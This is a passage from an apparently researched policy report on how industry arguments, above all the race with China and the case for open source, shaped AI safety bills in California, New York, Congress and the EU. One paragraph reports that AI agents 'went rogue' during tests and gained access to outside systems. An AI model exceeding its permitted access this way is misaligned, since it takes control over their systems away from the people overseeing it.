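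| Who should make the rules | HillFaith: both levels 57%, federal only 37%, states only 3% | AI Policy Institute (2026): states until Congress acts 50%, states indefinitely 20%, no state rules 16% |

Officials and the public became more worried at about the same time, with worry rising slightly more among officials. The most likely reason is that both groups were watching the same events. On preemption, aides seem more supportive than voters of regulating AI only at the federal level, but the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether to bar state rules, and HillFaith apparently did not ask aides this.

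The clearest gap between Congress and the public concerns China. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 1,477 messages about AI that members of Congress posted on Twitter between 2017 and 2019 with 4.9 million from the public. Software searched the messages for words associated with innovation, ethics or international competition. The share of Congress's messages that mentioned competition rose from almost none to about a quarter. Only about 4 percent of the public's messages mentioned it.

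Schiff then tested whether changes in the public's messages predicted changes in Congress's. In weeks when the public posted much more about AI than usual, Congress posted about 22 percent more. Schiff found a similar relationship for messages about innovation, but not for messages about competition. Members of Congress apparently did not adopt the race argument in response to public demand.

The test for competition was weak, however, because Congress posted only 187 messages about it in three years. Schiff also did not track companies separately, so the study cannot show whether members got the argument from executives, generals or one another. Messages about ethics grew faster than those about competition, reaching about half of Congress's messages on AI, so the spread of race talk in Washington was not crowding out talk of harm.

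### The channels that experts named

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about how companies influence officials. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Six were with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and foundations, five with researchers, four with European or British policy experts, and two with a current and a former congressional staffer. The team invited nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so companies could not give their own account.

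| Channel | Interviews that named it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding labs and supplying the computing power that researchers need |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding some facts about AI systems and publicizing others |
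| Status | 7 | Benefiting from executives' prestige and technical reputation |
| Influence through the media | 7 | Shaping news coverage that officials read |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Giving money, or invitations that raise an official's standing |

Interviewers showed people a list of channels and asked which mattered most, so the counts partly reflect the list. People in 15 interviews treated agenda-setting as important, but this does not show that it had more effect than the other channels. The low figure for donations is out of date, since the interviews took place 18 months before Leading the Future launched.

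Agenda-setting is the channel closest to framing. Interviewees said that companies regularly told policymakers to avoid regulation so that the United States could win an arms race with China. Others mentioned the claim that open source is "an engine of economic growth". Companies can also set the agenda without making an argument. When Anthropic published its safety policy and several companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, they gave officials a starting point for rules. The former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they know far more than the people questioning them. Yew and Judge described the same pattern in safety testing.

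Information management works because developers know things about their models that officials cannot easily check. Interviewees noted that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, and that companies said nothing about their training data. Companies were also quick to supply examples of responsible use. An official who sees only those examples may conclude that there is little to regulate without ever hearing an argument against regulation.

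Interviewees disagreed about the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and industry. Some thought it was not yet a major problem, and others expected it to grow once governments had rules to enforce. One example was Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticizing the technology industry, who helped found Mistral and then lobbied for more lenient European rules. Another was a top aide to Chuck Schumer who became a policy executive at Microsoft. According to Wei and colleagues, Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first closed forum on AI, though a company of its size might have had two seats anyway.

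Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, but they worried about how much influence companies had. They mostly feared weak rules or none. Fewer worried that large companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors, a charge that Andreessen and other critics of regulation often make.

### Eric Schmidt and the commission on AI

Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, is the best-documented case of a businessman bringing the race argument into government. He had once wanted Google to stay in China, arguing that this would help the country become more open. *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022) traces how he became one of the most prominent people warning about Chinese technology.

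In 2016 Schmidt became chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. Two years later, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. Its 15 members included Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle. The law that created the commission did not mention China, but the commission's 2021 final report mentioned it more than 600 times and warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

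The commission also wrote legislation. By Northrop's account, 54 of its proposals had become law by June 2022. When the commission closed, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue the work privately, and about a dozen of the commission's staff moved there. The project has held an AI expo in Washington (Fortune, 2025). In 2020, Schmidt also convened a private group to write a China strategy for the next administration, and two of the group's members joined the Biden administration.

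Members of Congress were already making the race argument more often in 2018 and 2019, as Schiff's count shows, so he did not introduce it there. But the commission turned a general worry into spending proposals and draft laws, and supplied experienced people to carry them out. Paul Lekas, a former commission staffer, said its work "redirected the conversation around AI in a geopolitical sense".

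Schmidt had a financial interest in the result. In 2022 he still owned about $5.3 billion of Alphabet stock and had invested in AI and defense companies. Northrop found no evidence that any of these companies received special treatment, and a spokesperson said commissioners would step aside from discussions where they believed they had a conflict. An investor who had worked with Schmidt called him "100 percent sincere". But *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*, by the campaign group Tech Transparency Project, reports that his private foundation invested $17 million in 2019, which the group counts among his ties to that industry. The investment might mean that he did not believe his own warnings, or only that he thought Chinese AI would succeed.

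The commission's effect on safety regulation is less clear than its effect on spending. It asked for $32 billion a year in civilian research funding, looser immigration rules for scientists and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, but two of its report's 16 chapters dealt with the responsible use of AI. Schmidt did use the China argument against regulation when asked about antitrust in 2022, saying, "The real issue is we need to compete against China and win."

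Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI, disputed the commission's central claim and thought the American lead would last. Schmidt later rejected one version of the race. In March 2025, he, Alexandr Wang and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned that a crash program to build superintelligence could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). That December, he again argued that the United States had to compete on all fronts (Schmidt, 2025, *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*).

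### Safety-minded funders and their staff

Foundations worried about catastrophic risks from AI have used some of the same methods. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The Horizon fellows it supported worked in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Transformer, several people who prepared the 2022 chip export controls had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office.

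Schmidt's network and the safety network overlapped. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked on Schmidt's commission, and was one of the two members of the private China group who joined the Biden administration. He later became head of RAND. Safety-minded people therefore helped spread a version of the race argument that called for restricting China's access to chips and was compatible with testing American models.

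In 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, was also indirectly paying two employees of the White House science office, and that more than a dozen others there had past ties to him. Schmidt Futures replied that 20 organizations had pooled money to help an underfunded office. Congress and federal agencies often lack technical staff, and outside money fills real vacancies, but a funder can choose which kind of expert an office gets without giving the expert any instructions.

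A foundation that sells no AI has less to gain from its advice than Google's former chief executive does, but it still has ties to the industry. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Wei was a RAND fellow when he interviewed experts about corporate influence. It is also hard to predict what funded experts will do. The former congressional staffer told Wei that extra technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to propose the most extreme forms of regulation, contrary to what critics of the safety fellowships expect.

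### Persuasion or cover?

An official who repeats a company's argument may have been persuaded by it, or may be using it to justify a position they already held. Samm Sacks's remark about attaching the word China to anything describes justification more than persuasion. The former staffer also described a subtler method, in which companies support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". Officials then hear one side more often, though nobody has changed their mind.

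One way to test whether officials use the companies' arguments as cover is to check whether they opposed regulation before they heard those arguments. The surveys give some support for the cover explanation, because Republican legislators were already less keen on formal regulation in 2021. But officials' positions were not fixed. Republican local officials became 25 points more favorable to regulation in a single year, contrary to the companies' arguments.

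People convinced by the race argument should also accept its inconvenient conclusions. Schmidt's commission held that the United States needed more foreign scientists to stay ahead of China, but Republicans in the survey by Jacobson and her colleagues were much less willing than Democrats to encourage such immigration. They may have had other reasons that outweighed the race, so this is only weak evidence that the argument does not determine positions by itself. Comparing what the same people say in public and in anonymous surveys would also help. If Republican aides privately favor state rules while the lawmakers they work for vote to override those rules, the lawmakers' public reasons may not be the ones that matter inside the office.

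Experiments would be more convincing, and researchers have run them on politicians for other subjects. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) gave local and state officials evidence on several policy disputes and found that they moved toward it even when it did not suit their party. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes a study of about 75 members of a Southern state legislature. Adam Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills, gave each member four of them at random, and looked at whether the briefings changed members' positions. This design makes up for the small number of lawmakers, because 75 members and 16 bills make about 1,200 combinations, about 300 of them with a briefing.

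A version for AI could test the premise of the race argument. Since 2023, China has required many generative AI services to pass a security assessment before public release. Researchers could tell a random half of legislators about that requirement, then ask all of them whether they support a testing law for American developers. Legislators who oppose the law because they think Chinese companies face no such rules should become more willing to support it once told. Those who use the race argument to justify opposition they hold for other reasons would probably keep their position and give a different reason.

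## Case histories of safety bills in California, New York, Washington and Brussels

Bills leave better records than private conversations do. Legislatures publish successive drafts, companies write letters about them, and governors and presidents usually explain what they sign or veto. Officials can give a presentable reason instead of the real one, but anyone can check whether their stated reasons include the companies' arguments and which provisions legislatures dropped between drafts.

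### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarized its terms. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It would also have had to hire outside auditors, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat, the state could have fined the developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

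Andreessen Horowitz led the public campaign against the bill. Its website, stopsb1047.com, claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and supplied a form letter for Californians to send their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, organized a letter in which start-ups claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false".

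The jail claim had a small basis in the text. The draft made developers certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, so an executive who deliberately lied to the state could have faced prosecution. Failing to foresee misuse, however, is not perjury. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) accepted that perjury requires willful conduct, but made the narrower complaint that executives would have to guess which vaguely defined risks to list.

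In its letter, the firm argued that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", so this was the worst time for new burdens, and that start-ups had no "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance. It also objected that the bill covered people who modified somebody else's model, saying this would discourage them from building on open models. In an interview that Andreessen Horowitz published, Anjney Midha predicted that open-source AI research in the United States would be "completely crushed".

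The open-source complaint was the strongest, since a duty to prevent harm is hardest to meet for a developer that can't withdraw its model. The claim to speak for small companies was less convincing. Transformer pointed out that IBM opposed the bill, Google opposed it unless amended, and Meta had "concerns". Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI.

Opponents included Democrats on the House Science Committee, who wrote to the speaker of the California Assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". OpenAI argued in its letter that American competitiveness and national security required federal rather than state rules.

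Wiener amended the bill on August 15. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* lists the main changes:

- Developers would submit ordinary statements about their safety tests, with no penalty for perjury.
- They would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent harm instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety.
- A researcher who spent less than $10 million adapting an open model would not count as its developer.
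- A smaller Board of Frontier Models would replace a proposed state agency.

The open-source argument therefore changed the bill. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, credited conversations with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders" for the changes. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic decided the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still sent a letter opposing the bill after the amendments.

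Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones could prove just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored whether a system was used for anything risky. He wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The message mentions neither China nor open source.

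Newsom's main objection, that the bill left out small models, was nearly the opposite of Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that it would reach too many small developers. He also rejected the view that only the federal government should act, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". The industry argument closest to his own was one that Amodei and OpenAI had both made, that the science was too young for detailed law.

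Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he left out of his message. The message opens with the fact that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which fits Culpepper's account of structural power. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, later said of Newsom, "He needs money from the tech industry" (quoted in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*). Opposition from Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress also made a veto easier to defend within his party. Polls gave him little guidance, since support for the bill ranged from 28 percent to more than 60 percent depending on the wording. He had signed more than a dozen narrower AI laws in the previous month, so he was not hostile to AI laws in general.

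### Why SB 53 became law

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047. Its June 2025 report mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had vetoed, in Transformer's judgment, but it barely discussed legal liability. Wiener wrote SB 53 to follow the report, and Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

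| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Before release | Assess the model, and do not release it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and a summary of the risk assessment |
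| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 53, the largest fine for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year. But the law requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaking those commitments can now bring a penalty.

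Early drafts of SB 53 were stronger. They required audits from 2030, covered companies with revenue above $100 million, allowed fines of up to $10 million and protected contractors who reported dangers. Wiener removed or cut back all of these provisions by September 5, after the Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0. The Assembly committee said the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". There was less public argument over these concessions than in 2024. According to Transformer, companies now made their case mostly to Wiener's office rather than in opinion articles, and complained about paperwork, trade secrets and differing state laws.

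That August, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they signed the EU's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final bill contains a more limited version, which lets California's emergency services office accept compliance with a federal law in place of some state requirements, but only if the federal law is at least as strict. OpenAI may have influenced this provision, though other companies wanted the same thing.

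The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations also cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small company can build a powerful model, and argued that a law aimed at large developers would therefore miss real dangers. Their letter quoted the working group, which had warned against thresholds based on company size. Months earlier, OpenAI had cited DeepSeek to the White House as a reason to free American developers from state rules, whereas the trade groups' argument, taken literally, supported a law that covered more companies.

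Arguments for open models had some influence on SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The law excludes harm from information that people could already get elsewhere in much the same form. The working group had recommended this test, known as marginal risk. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the group's report, had earlier helped Kapoor develop it as a method for judging open models.

Newsom's stated reasons for signing SB 53 cannot fully explain why he signed it after vetoing SB 1047. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (California Governor's Office, 2025) stresses public trust, the state's leadership in AI and the federal government's failure to act. But SB 53 keeps the computing threshold he criticized in his veto message and adds a test of company size, so if that was his real objection, he should have liked SB 53 less than SB 1047.

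The removal of SB 1047's harshest duties better explains why SB 53 became law. Anthropic supported SB 53, telling legislators that it would "formalize practices" that it and other leading developers already followed. No developer of advanced models had fully endorsed the earlier bill. The politics had also changed, as Trump was now president, Congress had tried to override state laws, and Newsom had become one of Trump's most prominent opponents. Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that opponents put millions of dollars into a late campaign against SB 53. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that by then he considered the remaining burden small.

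### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Alex Bores, whom a super PAC later spent millions to defeat, wrote it with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The bill, which was closer in substance to SB 1047 than to SB 53, prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Opponents made the same arguments they made against state rules in general, saying the bill would drive companies away and that no developer could cope with fifty different laws.

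A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed changes, so the decisive bargaining happened after both chambers had voted. Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed replacing most of the bill's text with that of SB 53, then compromised with the sponsors and signed the bill in December 2025.

| | As the legislature passed it | As Hochul and the sponsors agreed |
|---|---|---|
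| Which developers | Those spending more than $100 million on computing for training | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; developers publish and follow a safety framework |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
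| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York kept a much shorter deadline than California's usual 15 days and created an office to oversee developers, an idea California had dropped. But it gave up the ban on release and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

Hochul said that the law built on California's and gave the leading technology states a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind. That is a version of the industry's patchwork argument, and it gave her a reason to copy the weaker law, though it didn't stop New York from regulating. Another reason was that Trump had signed his order against state AI laws about a week earlier, and a law that matched California's would be harder to single out. She was also running for reelection in a state with rich technology donors. The sponsors knew that she could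 veto the bill if they refused her changes.

By 2026, audits were possible again in at least one state. Illinois passed SB 315, which requires outside verification of developers' key disclosures. OpenAI now counted California's, New York's and Illinois's laws among those it had supported. In Lehane (2026), *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, the company called the trend "reverse federalism", in which states adopt matching laws that Congress can later make national. This account omits that OpenAI had sought a way around California's requirements in August 2025, and that it does not appear among the registered supporters of SB 53 that the Assembly committee listed that September.

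### The moratorium and the Senate vote

In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a Republican budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters said that state laws would slow American companies and help China. Ted Cruz, who made that argument most forcefully in the Senate, rewrote the provision so that states enforcing AI laws would risk losing federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it and moved to strike the whole provision.

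Blackburn said the compromise could still let technology companies exploit children, musicians and conservatives. Tennessee had passed a law protecting singers from AI copies of their voices. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had also objected to losing their powers. These objections had little to do with dangerous frontier models, so the vote is poor evidence that senators wanted safety regulation of the kind in SB 1047.

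The Senate's 99 to 1 vote on July 1 to remove the moratorium overstates the opposition to it. The moratorium was going to fail once Blackburn left the deal, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Republican leaders also wanted to finish the budget bill, which gave the moratorium's supporters another reason to give up. Still, the vote shows that the race argument couldn't keep Senate Republicans united behind the moratorium, even though most of them accepted the argument's premise.

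Republican leaders tried again that autumn, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but dropped the idea in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial" and said that "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The article names Americans for Responsible Innovation as a leading defender of state laws and reports that its money comes from safety-focused donors, so this fight too had organized funding on both sides.

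### Trump's executive orders

Trump then acted without Congress. His order of December 11, 2025, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also threatened some broadband funds. Its opening section makes the race argument, saying the country is in a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

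The December order could not repeal any state law. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported that states were "increasingly" regulating AI. States may have moved faster because the White House had tried to stop them, or because Congress had still not acted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has fought each federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the order and maintains that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

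In March 2026 the White House gave Congress a legislative framework that recommended barring states from regulating how companies develop AI, while leaving them matters such as child protection. It also advised against creating a new federal regulator. The framework treated AI development as a matter of interstate commerce and national security, which turned the race argument into a legal claim about who should have authority over AI.

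The administration then moved some way toward safety regulation itself. In May 2026 Trump postponed the order on reviewing advanced models, and his remark about the lead over China is the clearest case of a decision-maker giving the race argument as the reason for delaying a safety measure. He still signed the order in June, with a shorter review period than the May version had.

OpenAI's response to the June order went further than the order. It proposed that the government be required to evaluate the most capable models before release but have no power to block their release, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026).

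### The Great American AI Act and OpenAI's September shift

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposed federal requirements for developers of frontier models in exchange for a three-year ban on states enforcing their own laws on model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could override all three existing state laws on frontier developers. The draft also proposed a permanent legal footing for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center.

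Critics on opposite sides objected to different parts of the draft. Industry, civil society groups and labor unions all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it as written, because it wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

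OpenAI called the draft a "productive step" in July. In another post, *Keeping America out in front on AI*, it warned that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies while China pursued "a national strategy and national standards". OpenAI had also cited China in March 2025, when it asked for voluntary testing and relief from state laws, but now it was asking for a national standard.

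On September 9 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for common testing, independent assessments, security standards, incident reports and required monitoring for models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. He wrote that the country "cannot win the AI era on capability alone", because people would not adopt systems they did not trust. He also endorsed four California bills, including one to set up a system of independent safety assessors, and acknowledged that OpenAI had not supported some of them before. He wrote that states should keep acting until Congress did.

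OpenAI's own mistakes are one explanation for its push for mandatory rules. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the announcement to incidents in which the company's agents had "gone rogue", including by gaining access to outside systems during tests. Lehane cited the recent jump in capabilities and the chief scientist's call for "extreme caution". But OpenAI had already proposed mandatory evaluations in June, so its position changed more gradually than the headlines suggested.

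OpenAI could also gain commercially. Three states had already imposed similar duties, so a federal law might cost it little and protect it from stricter state laws later. In August OpenAI had asked California to add rules to SB 53, and an expert told Fortune (2026) that safety might be only part of the motive. Lehane's proposal weakens the suspicion that OpenAI wants rules because they burden competitors more, since it would exempt start-ups and cover only a handful of well-funded laboratories about as rich as OpenAI. It would, however, keep OpenAI from being the only careful developer in a competitive market.

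In the same post, Lehane defended open models, writing that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name" and that most open models do not compete at the frontier. But the strongest are only months behind, and he predicted that they would approach today's frontier, so a rule based on capability would eventually have to cover them.

OpenAI's support did not produce a law, and Senate talks stalled the same month. As of December 2026, the state laws were still in force and no federal statute overrode them. Under Trump's 2025 order, states still faced the threat of lawsuits and lost grants. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which makes a preemption law without federal safety requirements very unlikely. A bill that combines preemption with safety requirements could still interest both parties, but Trump would also have to sign it.

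### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's original AI Act, proposed in April 2021, regulated AI by its use, with strict requirements for systems that sorted job applicants, for example. It hardly mentioned general-purpose models. In June 2023, after ChatGPT came out, the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of these models. Companies argued that responsibility should stay with whoever put a model to a risky use, as OpenAI had privately told European officials in 2022.

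In November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding duties. France had a developer to protect in Mistral, for which Cédric O was lobbying, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The final negotiations on the EU's AI Act nearly failed over the issue in December.

The compromise sets two levels of obligations. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and follow copyright law, and most must give technical information to regulators and to companies that build on the model. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The law presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

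Open-source developers won an exemption from the technical information duties, provided they publish the weights and explain how the model works. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which suggests that lawmakers accepted the case for openness in ordinary models but did not believe openness made the most powerful ones safe.

Two days after the deal, President Emmanuel Macron used the race argument, complaining that Europe would regulate things it would no longer produce or invent and that France was already far behind the Americans and the Chinese. France eventually voted for the law. Weeks after the member states had approved the text, Mistral released its closed model with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled, because Mistral's value as an independent European alternative had been central to the case for going easy on developers.

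### Simplification and delay

European leaders began revising the rules before most of them applied. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, delivered a report that listed heavy regulation of technology companies among the causes of Europe's weak growth. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. That month Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

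In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the European Commission for a two-year pause on the AI Act. The Commission refused. Four months later it proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, until December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the delay in May 2026.

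The Commission cited competitiveness and the fact that European bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to comply. The standards were late, so some delay would have been likely even without lobbying. But late standards can justify a short extension more easily than a general program of simplification, which followed two years of complaints from industry and pressure from Washington.

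The duties for general-purpose models survived and took effect in August 2025, and most frontier developers other than Meta signed the accompanying code of practice. Among its safety measures, the EU dropped its liability proposal but kept its testing and incident-reporting requirements.

### Where the arguments appear in official reasons

| Decision | Reasons the decision-maker gave | Race argument | Open-source argument |
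|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047, 2024 | Wrong threshold, too little evidence | No | No |
| Newsom signs SB 53, 2025 | Public trust, state leadership, federal inaction | No | No |
| Blackburn moves to strike the moratorium, 2025 | Harm to children, musicians and conservatives | Outweighed | No |
| Hochul signs the RAISE Act, 2025 | A common benchmark with California | No | No |
| Trump's order on state laws, 2025 | Companies must be free to win the race | Yes | No |
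| Trump postpones the safety order, 2026 | Protecting the lead over China | Yes | No |
| Macron criticizes the AI Act, 2023 | Europe is behind America and China | Yes | No |
| Commission proposes delays, 2025 | Competitiveness, late standards | In a general form | No |

Presidents, unlike governors, used the argument that the US is in an AI race with China. A president answers for the country's standing against China, while a governor worries more about companies leaving the state. Newsom listed California's leading companies in both his veto and his signing statement, so he may have been responding to the same competitive pressure at the state level. Trump's support for the race argument is weak evidence that it persuaded him, since several of his advisers came from the industry or had invested in it.

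Although the table suggests otherwise, the open-source argument changed the text of SB 1047, probably shaped a definition in SB 53 and won an exemption in Europe. It concerns a particular group that a rule might harm, so a legislator can answer it by adding a clause. No such clause would satisfy someone who believes that any burden helps China. An official who accepts this race argument has to weaken the whole rule, delay it or drop it, while one who doesn't can ignore the argument.

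Public attention explains some of the differences. The moratorium became a well-known fight, senators had to vote on it in public, and the industry lost. The cuts to SB 53 concerned audits, revenue thresholds and contractors, and a governor and two legislators did the final bargaining over the RAISE Act. Culpepper expects business to do well when an issue gets little public attention, and the industry did well in both of these cases.

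SB 1047 is the awkward case, because it attracted more attention than SB 53 and still failed. Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is" in Silicon Valley. But the attention came mostly from people in technology and politics. More than a third of Californians had no view on whether the bill should pass, so voters were unlikely to punish a veto. Industry was also more united than it would be a year later, and the decision rested with one person, Governor Gavin Newsom, who had national ambitions.

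In the American cases, a bill's distance from existing company practice predicts its outcome better than the attention it received. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state bills through June 2026, found that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones resembling industry practice became law. Neither California nor New York enacted a ban on releasing dangerous models, but both required companies to publish a safety framework. Companies can influence these outcomes well before a bill exists, because the practices they adopt voluntarily become the standard that legislators consider reasonable.

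The incidents of 2026 changed that standard faster than advertising had. California was unwilling to require independent audits in September 2025. Within a year, Illinois had required them, Massachusetts was considering them, and OpenAI was asking Congress to make independent assessment mandatory.
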